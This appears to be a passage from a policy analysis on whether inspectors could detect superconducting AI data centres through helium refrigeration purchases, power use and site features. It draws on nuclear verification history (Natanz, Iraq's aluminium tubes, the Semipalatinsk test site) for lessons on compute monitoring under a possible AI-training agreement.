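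There are few suppliers more because the market is small than because the machines are hard to build. The technology is old enough that Byrns (1984) already described plans for four 8 kW machines at HERA in Hamburg in a handbook on large helium refrigerators. The compressors resemble those in industrial refrigeration, and makers of air separation plants know how to build cold heat exchangers and turbines. A country with those industries could probably learn to build helium plants within years if it had a strong reason to, whereas copying ASML's machines would be far harder.

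Superconducting processors could also weaken chip tracking. US rules classify AI chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The threshold for the strictest controls is 4,800. imec's proposed processing unit would score 39,200, based on 2,450 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The definition does not mention silicon, so it should cover such a processor if regulators treat the stack as one integrated circuit.

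US rules require chip factories to presume that advanced chips made with certain generations of transistor technology are restricted unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a low transistor count. Superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions instead of transistors, so a factory making it could fall outside the presumption. The factory might not need ASML's most advanced machines either, because the wires in imec's latest superconducting circuit are about 30 nanometres wide. If superconducting chips came from a wider range of factories, records of who buys large refrigerators would become more useful for enforcement.

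### The case for reporting sales

A reporting rule would be a lighter measure than export licensing. For each large plant they sold, suppliers would tell a national authority or an international monitor the buyer, the delivery address, the cooling power at each temperature and the stated purpose. The rule should cover domestic sales, which export controls miss.

A reporting threshold of 1 kW at 4.5 K would fit both the market and the risk. Air Liquide's custom plants start at that size. At the earlier estimate of 2 kW per imec stack, 1 kW could cool about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly the size of the smallest conventional data centre that satellites can reliably detect. A 10 kW threshold would produce fewer reports but exempt refrigerators able to cool up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

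Reports from suppliers would give a monitor a year or more of warning in most cases. Suppliers could file them with little effort, since they already hold the information and sell few plants of this size. A buyer could give a false purpose, but the monitor would still know where to look. If the buyer claimed the plant was for a physics laboratory, for example, the monitor would soon question that claim if it visited and found no accelerator.

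The most serious weakness is that reports from Linde and Air Liquide would not cover sales by Chinese manufacturers. Even if Chinese refrigerators were smaller than the largest European ones, an operator could run several side by side. A single 4.5 kW machine could cool about 45,000 H100-equivalents, based on imec's figures. If China joined an agreement limiting AI training, its manufacturers could report under the same rules, though other parties would want to check their records. Without China, reporting would be useful mainly for finding undeclared sites elsewhere.

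Legitimate buyers are a smaller problem. Air Liquide (2026) lists synchrotrons and fusion reactors among the uses of its standard refrigerators, and many of these belong to public laboratories, which already publish their tenders. Private quantum companies would have more to lose from disclosure, because the size and date of an order could reveal their plans to competitors. A confidential register would address much of that concern. Orders from these companies may become more common, since Hansen says more companies are visiting Fermilab to learn how to scale up.

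Existing plants are harder to track because a register of new sales would miss them. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten note that even perfect tracking of new chip production would leave a need to find the chips that already exist when an agreement begins. Parties would have to declare their working and disused helium plants at the start, then report transfers and changes of use. For example, Fermilab's *Cryogenic Capabilities* describes two refrigerators from the Tevatron, the lab's former collider, that now cool equipment for a smaller accelerator.

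Upgrades would need reporting too. CERN is adding 2 kW to one of the LHC's 18 kW refrigerators, which by imec's figures is enough to cool another 20,000 H100-equivalents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is seeking a new refrigerator, compressors and oil removal system for a research reactor but keeping the old helium storage vessel, according to a tender published on BidNet Direct. Work like this might not be visible in satellite photographs, and it would leave the laboratory with a used refrigerator to scrap, store or pass on.

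## Rack-sized coolers in ordinary buildings: where the cryogenic signature disappears

A small superconducting computer might not need a separate helium plant. imec has suggested that commercial coolers "the size of three traditional server racks" could serve a system like its shoebox design, and Flaherty describes rack-based cooling for Snowcap's chips. The cooling equipment would then be indoors, and satellite images would show no compressor hall or row of helium tanks. Coolers on sale in 2026 do not meet either description. But a refrigerator able to remove the 1 kW of heat that imec projects for one stack already fits inside an ordinary industrial building.

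### What three racks of coolers can do

Most small coolers for 4 K are of two related kinds, Gifford–McMahon and pulse-tube. *Review of Refrigeration Methods* (Radebaugh, 2020) explains how they work. A valve connects the cold end alternately to high-pressure and low-pressure helium, about once a second. Incoming gas passes through a regenerator, a porous column that absorbs its heat and gives it back when the flow reverses. At the far end of the column, the gas expands and cools whatever is attached there. Manufacturers had sold over 40,000 Gifford–McMahon coolers for 4 K by 2015, and hospital MRI scanners commonly use them.

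The most powerful pulse-tube cooler on the market removes 5 W at 4.2 K and a further 65 W at 45 K, according to Bluefors' *PT450 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*. It uses 25 to 27 kW of electricity. Its compressor is about a metre long, 65 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres high, so it takes up roughly the floor space of a server rack. Three of these coolers would remove 15 W at 4.2 K, less than a sixtieth of the heat from one imec stack.

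imec may have been thinking of a turbine machine, a small version of the helium plants at CERN. Air Liquide's *HELIAL refrigerators* (2026) lists a standard model that removes 1 kW at 4.5 K using 315 kW of electricity. Air Liquide's *HELIAL liquefiers* (2026) gives the dimensions of a sister model with the same compressor power. The compressor is 3.7 metres long and the cold box 3.7 metres tall, and with the oil removal unit they cover about 16 square metres, before any space for access. That is more like 22 racks than three. The cold box would be too tall for most offices but not for a warehouse.

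The published figures for Snowcap's cooling are inconsistent. Flaherty divides a GPU's 1,200 W by Snowcap's claimed gain of 25 to get 48 W, then adds about 100 W for the cooler. But the 25-fold gain that Reuters reported already includes the electricity for cooling, so 48 W should be the total. If the chip itself released 48 W at 4.5 K, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 3.2 kW to remove that heat, well over twice what the GPU uses. For the total to be 48 W, the chip could release only about 0.2 W if cooled by a large plant, or about 0.01 W if cooled by a pulse-tube cooler.

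Snowcap's claim therefore depends on efficient refrigeration, which small coolers do not provide. Flaherty adds that Snowcap hopes to use cooling technology from PsiQuantum, whose cabinets in Brisbane will get their helium from Linde's plant. "Rack-based" may mean racks with pipes to a central refrigerator, which could be as visible as PsiQuantum's.

### Electricity per watt, by size of machine

According to Radebaugh, real machines range from under 1% of the ideal (Carnot) efficiency for coolers below 2 W to about 35% for the largest plants. Valves account for much of the loss in small coolers.

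The table shows how specific power falls as machines get larger. The data for the smallest cooler come from Bluefors' *PT405 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*, and those for the 2.7 W model come from *There and Back Again* (Hansen and Tatkowski, 2026). The liquefier figures are converted from Radebaugh's efficiencies, and the last row repeats CERN's measurement.

| Machine | Cooling near 4 K | Electricity | Specific power (W/W) | Share of ideal efficiency |
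|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pulse-tube cooler | 0.5 W | 4.5–5 kW | 9,000–10,000 | Under 1% |
| Large pulse-tube cooler | 2.7 W | 13 kW | 4,800 | 1.5% |
| Largest pulse-tube cooler | 5 W | 25–27 kW | 5,000–5,400 | 1.3–1.4% |
| Small helium liquefiers | Varies | Varies | 600–1,400 | 5–12% |
| Smallest standard turbine refrigerator | 100 W | 45 kW | 450 | 15% |
| Large standard turbine refrigerator | 1,000 W | 315 kW | 315 | 21% |
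| One LHC refrigerator | 18,000 W | 4.2 MW | 230 | 28–29% |

Most of the improvement in efficiency comes between 5 W and 100 W. The smallest turbine refrigerator is about 11 times as efficient as the largest pulse-tube cooler. CERN's machines have 180 times the capacity of that refrigerator but are only twice as efficient. Holmes and Van Sciver (2021), in *Refrigeration Systems for Quantum, Cryogenic Computing*, pointed out this gap in the market and called for machines of about 10 W that need less than 1,000 W/W. They thought this could be done by adding an expansion stage to a Gifford–McMahon cooler or by building miniature turbine coolers, and expected both to cost more. Bluefors' 5 W model narrows the gap in capacity but is no more efficient than the 2.7 W one.

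Liquefiers are also inefficient computer coolers. Air Liquide's largest standard liquefier uses 315 kW to make 150 litres of liquid helium an hour, and boiling helium at that rate removes about 110 W of heat. A refrigerator drawing the same power removes 1,000 W because it also uses the cold of the returning vapour.

### Removing one kilowatt in two ways

Suppose a superconducting computer gives off 1 kW at about 4 K. If imec's projection is right, that is one stack, with the computing capacity of about 20,000 H100s. At the more cautious 2 kW per stack used earlier, it is half a stack, or 10,000 H100s. The operator could use 200 of Bluefors' largest coolers or one large standard refrigerator from Air Liquide:

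200 coolers × 25 kW = 5 MW

1 refrigerator × 315 kW = 0.315 MW

The small coolers need 16 times as much electricity. Some Gifford–McMahon coolers are slightly more efficient, removing 2 W of heat with 7.5 kW of electricity, but the operator would need 500 of them, which would still draw 3.75 MW.

| | 200 pulse-tube coolers | One turbine refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for cooling | 5 MW | 0.315 MW |
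| Floor area of the machines | About 130 m² for the compressors alone | About 16 m² |
| Computing capacity (estimate) | 10,000–20,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000–20,000 H100-equivalents |
| What an analyst would infer from the power, at Abilene's ratio | 4,300 H100-equivalents | 270 H100-equivalents |

Small coolers would restore most of the power signature. GPUs with the same computing capacity would use 12 to 23 MW at Abilene's ratio, so the power advantage of superconducting logic would shrink to a factor of two to five, before counting memory and room-temperature servers. All 5 MW would leave the building as heat, through chillers that look like those of any 5 MW data centre. An analyst would see no sign of helium but would underestimate the computing capacity by only a factor of two to five, a much smaller error than a large, efficient plant could cause.

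The comparison is slightly unfair to the small coolers, because each one also removes 65 W at 45 K. Hansen and Tatkowski of Fermilab convert this warmer cooling into an equivalent amount at 4.5 K by comparing the ideal work needed at each temperature. For the 2.7 W cooler, this reduces the specific power from 4,800 to about 1,700 W/W. The same conversion gives the 5 W model about 2,300 W/W. The 200 coolers would then match a 2.2 kW refrigerator that uses around 0.7 MW, and the gap would be sevenfold instead of sixteenfold. This applies only if the computer can use all the warmer cooling. imec's design might, since its memory runs at 77 K and could give off far more heat than its processors.

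Operators have a strong financial reason to avoid hundreds of small coolers. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the extra 4.7 MW would cost about $2.9 million a year. Scaling down from the Chicago price suggests roughly $7 million for a 1 kW refrigerator, although the formula is unreliable over so wide a range. At that price, the saving would pay for the refrigerator in two or three years. Hansen and Tatkowski similarly find that, for quantum computers, 200 pulse-tube coolers serving 100 dilution refrigerators would draw 2.6 MW, over 2 MW more than a central plant.

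The main drawback of a central plant is that one failed compressor can warm up every machine connected to it, whereas losing one of 200 rack-sized coolers would hardly matter. A cautious operator might accept some inefficiency to avoid that risk, but probably not a sixteenfold increase in electricity use.

The standard turbine refrigerator of roughly 100 W to a few kilowatts is therefore the hardest case for an outside observer, because it fits indoors and is efficient enough to keep most of the superconducting advantage. Such machines are ordinary commercial products. Linde Kryotechnik's *LR-Series*, for example, covers 100 to 2,500 W at 4.5 K.

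### Cryogenic modules designed for computer rooms

Two quantum computing suppliers presented refrigerators in 2026 that look more like computer room equipment than laboratory apparatus. Bluefors' *Introducing the Modular Cryogenic Platform* describes vacuum chambers that connect to form one large cold space. Each module can hold up to 800 kilograms of hardware, and the buyer can add cooling units or wiring later without replacing the chamber. Bluefors designed the modules for computing centres, with a low height, a small footprint and a customisable exterior. It planned to deliver the first multi-module system in late 2026.

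IBM announced a similar approach on 19 August 2026. Its earlier quantum computers sit in separate cylindrical vessels, so the connections between processors are long and noisy. The new design uses box-shaped cells made of aluminium panels. The cells stand side by side, so short cables can connect neighbouring processors through a cold tunnel. Each cell has its own vacuum chamber and cooling hardware. IBM has demonstrated two connected cells and plans to use the design in Starling, a large error-corrected quantum computer that it expects in 2029.

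Both products are built for dilution refrigerators and are not ready-made coolers for a superconducting AI machine. Most dilution refrigerators currently use pulse-tube coolers for the 4 K stage. A module with ten of the largest pulse-tube coolers would remove 50 W at 4 K and use about 250 kW. By imec's projections, that would cool hardware equal to 500 to 1,000 H100s.

The modules matter more because they will make cryogenic equipment normal in data centres. A few years ago, finding helium compressors and vacuum vessels in one would have been striking. If computing centres start to host quantum machines routinely, such equipment will usually have an innocent explanation.

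### Nitrogen for cables and for ordinary chips

Data centres may also install cryogenic equipment unrelated to quantum or superconducting processors. Some superconductors work at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and a cable made from them can carry a large current in far less space than copper needs. This is attractive in AI data centres, where a single row of racks can draw megawatts. VEIR, a Massachusetts start-up backed by Microsoft, is developing nitrogen-cooled cables for this purpose.

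A cable would need little nitrogen. If heat leaked in at an assumed 2 watts per metre, a kilometre of cable would boil off just under a tonne of nitrogen a day, or one lorry load about every four weeks. Even so, an otherwise conventional GPU site with such a cable would have a nitrogen tank and regular deliveries. It would be a mistake to treat the tank as evidence of superconducting processors, though the cable would not explain a helium compressor.

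Ordinary silicon chips can benefit from liquid-nitrogen temperatures too, because their wires have less resistance and their transistors leak less current. The ETA10, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, ran its processors in liquid nitrogen. Holmes and Van Sciver expect large computers of this kind to work at temperatures between 50 and 150 K.

In July 2025 Yogendra Joshi, a programme manager at DARPA, estimated what it would take to cool a data centre by boiling delivered nitrogen. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, starts with a 5 MW site and assumes that cold chips could do the same work on 111 kW, a 45-fold improvement. Each kilogram of nitrogen absorbs about 200,000 joules as it boils, so the calculation for one year is:

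111,000 watts × 31.5 million seconds ÷ 200,000 joules per kilogram ≈ 18 million kilograms

The nitrogen would cost $4.4 million a year at 25 cents a kilogram, the same as electricity for the original 5 MW site at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 45-fold improvement would therefore save no money, even before counting heat leaking in from the surroundings, which Joshi left out.

Deliveries would reveal such a site. It would need 18,000 tonnes a year, or 49 tonnes a day, which is two full lorries a day if each carries as much as those that supplied CERN. Anyone watching the gate could count the lorries, and the supplier would have a record of each delivery. The building's electricity use of 111 kW would attract no attention.

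An operator would have an obvious reason to run its own refrigerator instead of buying nitrogen. Hansen and Tatkowski give 5 W of electricity per watt of cooling for a large plant at 77 K, so removing 111 kW would take about 0.56 MW. At Joshi's electricity price, that would cost roughly $490,000 a year, a ninth of the cost of the nitrogen. Heavy nitrogen traffic is a strong clue to a cryogenic facility, but its absence does little to rule one out, because a site with its own refrigerator would not need the deliveries.

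### How small is too small to recognise from outside?

The table combines these results with earlier estimates. It assumes that each imec stack produces 2 kW of heat and that turbine refrigerators do the cooling. Total electricity includes allowances for cold memory and for room-temperature equipment, which is assumed to draw 1 to 10% of the power that GPUs of equal capacity would need. Gas storage follows SLAC's ratio of 18 cubic metres per kilowatt. All the figures are rough estimates for hardware that nobody has built.

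| Cooling at 4.5 K | H100-equivalents | Total electricity | Helium gas storage | Likely appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 1,000 | 0.1–0.2 MW | 2 m³ | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 1 kW | 10,000 | 0.5–1.6 MW | 18 m³ | Chillers, perhaps one gas tank |
| 3 kW | 30,000 | 2–5 MW | 54 m³ | More chillers or a small cooling tower, one or more gas tanks |
| 10 kW | 100,000 | 5–16 MW | 180 m³ | Cooling towers and large gas tanks |

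An outside observer can probably learn little about a site with less than about 3 kW of cooling, because several kinds of evidence weaken at around that size. Total electricity use falls towards 3.2 MW, the size of the largest data centre that Clymer's classifier missed. The helium would fit in one or two tanks that could pass for propane storage. Suppliers' standard ranges also end at 1 to 2.5 kW, and above that a buyer normally needs a custom plant.

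By imec's projections, 3 kW of cooling would support about 30,000 H100-equivalents. A GPU site with that capacity would use around 35 MW, well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably find data centres. The limit could easily be three times higher or lower. If each junction released the highest energy published for imec's technology, the same 3 kW would support only about 4,000 H100-equivalents, and superconducting hardware would add little to the computing capacity that observers can already miss.

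The limit also applies only to recognising an unknown site. An analyst who already had an address could use thermal images and electricity records to check whether the building used 2 MW around the clock, but not to determine what the power was for.

Below the limit, a monitor would need records to know where to look, because the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW are too many to visit, even without counting factories and laboratories. Sales records would narrow the search considerably. Many sites in this range could use standard refrigerators of under 1 kW, so a register of only larger machines would miss them unless it added up each buyer's purchases. An order for 200 large pulse-tube coolers would be easier to trace, because each exceeds the 1.5 W threshold for US export controls.

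Maintenance leaves records as well. Air Liquide offers to install its refrigerators, train the staff and monitor them remotely, so it may know whether a refrigerator is running and how hard. Gifford–McMahon coolers need new seals about once a year and a new oil filter every year or two. Bluefors quotes 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, between services for its largest model. These records would show that a cooler was in use at a particular address, but rarely what it was cooling.

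Only a visit could settle whether an ordinary building houses a superconducting computer. A 1 kW refrigerator would be easy to spot inside, with a compressor the size of a van and a cold box taller than the racks. An inspector could read its rated capacity from the nameplate and measure the heat it was removing, which would set an upper limit on how much computing the cold hardware could be doing. That limit would depend on knowing how much heat the chips release per operation, and a tenfold error in that figure would cause a tenfold error in the computing capacity. The inspector would also need to see the chips or their purchase records, count the memory and servers, and check whether the wiring led to qubits, magnets or processors.

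## Two nuclear precedents: gas centrifuges and a misidentified Soviet test site

Monitors who cannot recognise a small site from outside have to rely on purchase records, human sources and inference. Nuclear history offers some evidence of how well these work, because uranium enrichment lost most of its power signature when centrifuges replaced an older method that used about fifty times as much electricity. It also offers a precedent for trying to work out what an unfamiliar facility is for, in a Soviet test site that American analysts watched for nearly two decades.

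### From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium-235 has virtually the same chemistry as the more common uranium-238, so plants have to separate the two by weight (IEER 2004). Uranium-238 is only a little over 1% heavier.

In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. The most that one barrier can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is the square root of the ratio of the molecules' weights:

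√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Reactor fuel with 3% uranium-235 has about 4.3 times the natural ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. To reach that level by gaseous diffusion, the gas must pass through at least 340 barriers, and compressors must restore its pressure after each one. A centrifuge instead spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. If each centrifuge raised the ratio by an assumed 30%, six steps would be enough, but a plant would still need thousands of centrifuges because each one handles so little gas.

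According to Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment*, diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, and modern centrifuges use about 50. The table converts these figures into average power. The first row assumes that enriching the uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 SWU.

| Annual output | SWU a year | Power with diffusion | Power with centrifuges |
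|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one bomb | 5,000 | 1.4 MW | 0.03 MW |
| Fuel for one large reactor | 110,000 | 31 MW | 0.6 MW |
| Capacity of France's centrifuge plant in 2016 | 7,500,000 | 2,140 MW | 43 MW |

The French plant, at Tricastin, replaced a diffusion plant that opened in 1978, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. A fall in power use from about two gigawatts to a few tens of megawatts is similar to the estimated difference between Abilene and its superconducting equivalent. But the centrifuge figure describes commercial plants, while imec's 40-fold gain is only a projection.

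Diffusion plants were hard to overlook. IEER (2005) describes the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the largest industrial building in the world when it was built. The government chose Tennessee partly because the region had enough coal and hydroelectric power to run the plant. Nearly all that electricity became heat, which the plant had to release. By contrast, a centrifuge plant making uranium for one bomb a year could run on about as much electricity as a modest office building and needs no conspicuous cooling equipment.

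Heavy power use did not guarantee detection even before centrifuges spread. Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s included electromagnetic separation, which sorts uranium isotopes with large magnets. FAS's *Uranium Production* says that this method needs enormous amounts of electricity, and that Iraq chose it because it was fairly simple and the magnet material was obtainable. After the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies learned that the programme went far beyond any intelligence organisation's estimate, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry. Iraq had not brought its separation plants to full operation, which may partly explain why their power use had not exposed them.

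Superconducting computing would be easier to detect than centrifuges were, at least at large sites. Centrifuges eliminated the compressors and cooling equipment and added nothing comparable outdoors. A large superconducting site would still have a visible helium plant, so the centrifuge comparison fits best below about 3 kW of cooling.

### How Natanz and Fordow became known

Human sources and intelligence work, not electricity use, revealed Iran's two best-known enrichment plants to the public. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named a secret nuclear site near Natanz. The group gave the right location but described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December a Washington research group identified it as a probable centrifuge plant from commercial satellite images, which showed large underground halls not yet covered with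 earth. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant with centrifuges already installed.

In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a brief letter about Fordow, a centrifuge plant it had built inside a mountain near Qom. A few days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each produced 1 SWU a year using 50 kilowatt-hours, they would draw about 17 kilowatts in total. Iran's early machines were less efficient than modern ones, but even ten times that amount would not stand out on an electricity grid.

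Centrifuge technology also spread through people. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts how Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for the European enrichment company Urenco, helped copy its centrifuge blueprints, which he then used to build a plant in Pakistan. Khan's network later supplied Iran, and Western intelligence agencies eventually penetrated the network. A superconducting computing project would also depend on suppliers and experienced specialists, any of whom might reveal it.

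Natanz and Fordow are encouraging examples for monitors, but they are a biased sample because undiscovered plants would not appear in the record. Intelligence agencies had also been studying Iran closely for years. They would have less reason to watch a private company in a friendly country, and might not notice the same clues there.

### Aluminium tubes and the wrong question

Iraq is the best-documented case of a purchase that misled analysts. In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium-alloy tubes, and agencies obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's expertise on centrifuges, thought they were more likely bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

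The dispute reached the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), which had identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant, reports that about ten agencies each had one vote. The CIA won a majority, while the Department of Energy and the State Department dissented. Voting was a poor way to settle a technical question because it gave agencies that knew little about centrifuges as much weight as the specialists.

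According to the WMD Commission, the tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they did not know them. When a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

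The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that enriching uranium with them was possible but inefficient. A prototype Iraq built before the Gulf War had four to five times the separating capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country with a secret programme had operated.

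CIA analysts gave great weight to the fact that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could, but this was weak evidence of what they were for, and the rocket explanation fitted better. A helium refrigerator would pose the same problem if its specification suited an accelerator as well as a superconducting computer.

The price of the tubes illustrates the same mistake. The October estimate treated Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that the tubes were a high priority. But an American manufacturer had quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 per tube, even without Iraq's strict tolerances. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the department's analysts as effectively shut out of the process, even though their technical work proved correct.

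Some analysts treated evidence against the centrifuge theory as further support for it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a "cover story". They were partly reacting to 1991, when the same agencies had discovered how much they had missed in Iraq, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. A monitor that had failed to find one superconducting site could easily become too suspicious of the next large helium plant.

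The missing purchases should have carried more weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports the Department of Energy's argument that a real centrifuge programme would have sought hundreds of thousands of other specific components, and there was no sign of this. A monitor could similarly check for purchases of the chips, memory and servers that a suspected AI site would need. Finding none would be strong evidence against the suspicion only if the monitor's records were good enough that such purchases would be expected to appear in them.

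The IAEA's director reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The United States invaded that month anyway. American investigators later found no sign that Iraq had a centrifuge programme after 1991. The tubes' strict tolerances had impressed the CIA, but the investigators found that Iraqi engineers, afraid of their superiors and short of time, had tightened them in the hope of making the rockets more accurate.

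The rocket explanation did not fit every detail neatly, since Iraq was accepting lower-quality domestic tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import better ones. The Department of Energy's experts were right about the tubes, but the department still wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because of purchases of magnets and balancing machines that also had other uses.

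Human sources misled the agencies too. Almost all their information about supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger were based on forged documents. An informant's claim about a secret computing site would therefore need independent confirmation, ideally from purchase records or an inspection.

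### The site that American analysts called URDF-3

The Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, posed the opposite problem. American analysts knew where it was and had good pictures of it, but could not work out what it was for. The CIA called it URDF-3, for "unidentified research and development facility three", and the Air Force called it PNUT, for "possible nuclear underground test".

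A declassified CIA review of an experiment held in July 1974 shows how much analysts could see of the Soviet site. The analyst who wrote it knew that the site had four security fences, a crane on rails and a building 15 metres deep whose upper parts stuck out of the ground. The experiment was meant to reveal more: a self-described psychic received the coordinates and tried to picture the site. He drew a good likeness of the crane, but he also described a swimming pool and a 150-metre antenna that did not exist, and said there was nothing underground. The analyst judged the experiment a failure and pointed out that someone unable to check the claims could not have told the true ones from the false.

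Major General George Keegan, who headed Air Force intelligence until January 1977, believed that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon there to destroy American missiles. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977) set out the case in *Aviation Week*. The site turned out to be testing reactors for nuclear rockets, which produce thrust by heating hydrogen in a reactor and expelling it. The table compares the beam-weapon interpretation with the explanations that *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) gives for the same evidence.

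| What analysts detected | Beam-weapon interpretation | Actual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A building about 210 by 60 metres | Housing for a particle accelerator | Building for testing three reactors |
| Steel segments for spheres 18 metres across | Vessels to capture energy from nuclear explosions | Underground tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Rail tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Cooling for the tubes that carried the beam | Propellant for the rocket reactors |
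| Five rings of sensors around the building | Equipment to track the beam | Monitors for radiation released by open-air tests |
| Large hydrogen flames | Energy released by weapon tests | Exhaust from reactor tests |

The hydrogen deliveries are especially relevant to a search for superconducting computers because analysts correctly identified the liquid hydrogen but misunderstood its use. They had evidence of large-scale cryogenic equipment, and Keegan's supporters fitted it into the theory they already held. Some American scientists rightly doubted the theory, objecting that hydrogen was too dangerous to use as a coolant, but this did not explain why the hydrogen was there.

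The steel spheres caused a similar argument. Physicists first doubted that Soviet engineers could weld steel thick enough to contain a nuclear explosion, and Keegan's side replied that a newly discovered welding process made it possible. The thick-walled spheres they were debating did not exist. The builders could use fairly thin metal for the real tanks because concrete filled the gap between each tank and the surrounding rock.

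Most of the American government did not accept Keegan's theory. The CIA's scientific advisers rejected it, and in 1977 President Carter and his defence secretary said publicly that there was no sign of a Soviet breakthrough. Robinson reports that physicists and CIA advisers proposed about 20 alternatives, including a test site for supersonic ramjet engines and one for commercial nuclear reactors. The reactor theory was close to the truth, but the Air Force believed it had ruled that theory out.

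Pike found no indication that anyone had suggested nuclear rockets. The United States had ended its nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began, and the Soviet Union had not announced one, so analysts had little reason to consider the idea. Soviet operators also scheduled reactor tests for times when American imaging satellites were not overhead. More photographs of the same buildings would probably not have resolved the argument.

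The first reactor at the complex, called Baykal-1, reached a sustained chain reaction on 7 March 1975, according to NTI's *Baykal-1 (Baikal) Research Reactor Complex*. CIA's *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (October 1991) described nearly full-scale tests of nuclear rocket fuel from 1975 onwards and mentioned earlier fuel testing at Semipalatinsk. Heavy redactions make it unclear when the agency connected this work with URDF-3. Public confirmation came from a visit in September 1992 by a group that included Elliot Kennel, 19 years after Keegan had started following the subject. Kennel's trip report provided many of Pike's explanations.

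The visit did not answer every question. American intelligence had reportedly observed more than six tests around 1976, which does not match the dates Soviet scientists gave. The beam-weapon theory also had a small basis in fact, since researchers had used another reactor at Semipalatinsk to test ideas for powering lasers.

The mistaken theory had consequences long before anyone corrected it. According to Pike, the uproar gave political momentum to an expansion of American beam-weapon research, including work on a space-based laser that began in 1978. Under an agreement to limit AI training, a false alarm about an unexplained refrigeration plant could similarly encourage a government to speed up its own AI programme.

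A superconducting AI site should be less mysterious than URDF-3, because companies have published designs and analysts already know that such a machine is possible. They are more likely to have trouble choosing between several familiar explanations, as with the quantum computer in Brisbane. But the published designs might also mislead analysts, who could overlook a site that doesn't resemble imec's proposal or mistake an unrelated cryogenic plant for a superconducting AI site because it does.

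### Uranium leaves traces that computing does not

Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over anyone monitoring computing, because enrichment processes a physical material that they can weigh and sample. Uranium cannot disappear inside a plant. If 3% fuel is the product and the waste still contains 0.25% uranium-235, the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of fuel is:

(3 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 6.0 kilograms

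An inspector can compare the uranium entering a declared plant with the product and waste leaving it, and investigate any shortfall. Nobody can track computation this way, because an operator can copy training data or a finished model without using up the original.

Uranium particles also persist on floors and equipment, where inspectors can collect them with a cotton cloth. In 2003 the IAEA detected highly enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated the building before allowing inspectors to take samples. A computing site leaves no comparable residue. If the processors had been removed, an inspector might find a helium refrigerator and empty racks, but neither would show whether the site had trained an AI model.

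Physical traces still need interpretation. Inspectors found highly enriched uranium at Natanz too, which suggested at first that Iran might have made it there. Later comparisons with components from Pakistan largely supported Iran's explanation that the equipment had arrived contaminated, so most of the enrichment had probably taken place in another country.

The IAEA could investigate Natanz because Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its nuclear material. An agreement on AI training would need to give inspectors similar rights of access. Speed would matter more than it does for uranium, since they would have to arrive while the processors, memory and operating records were still there.
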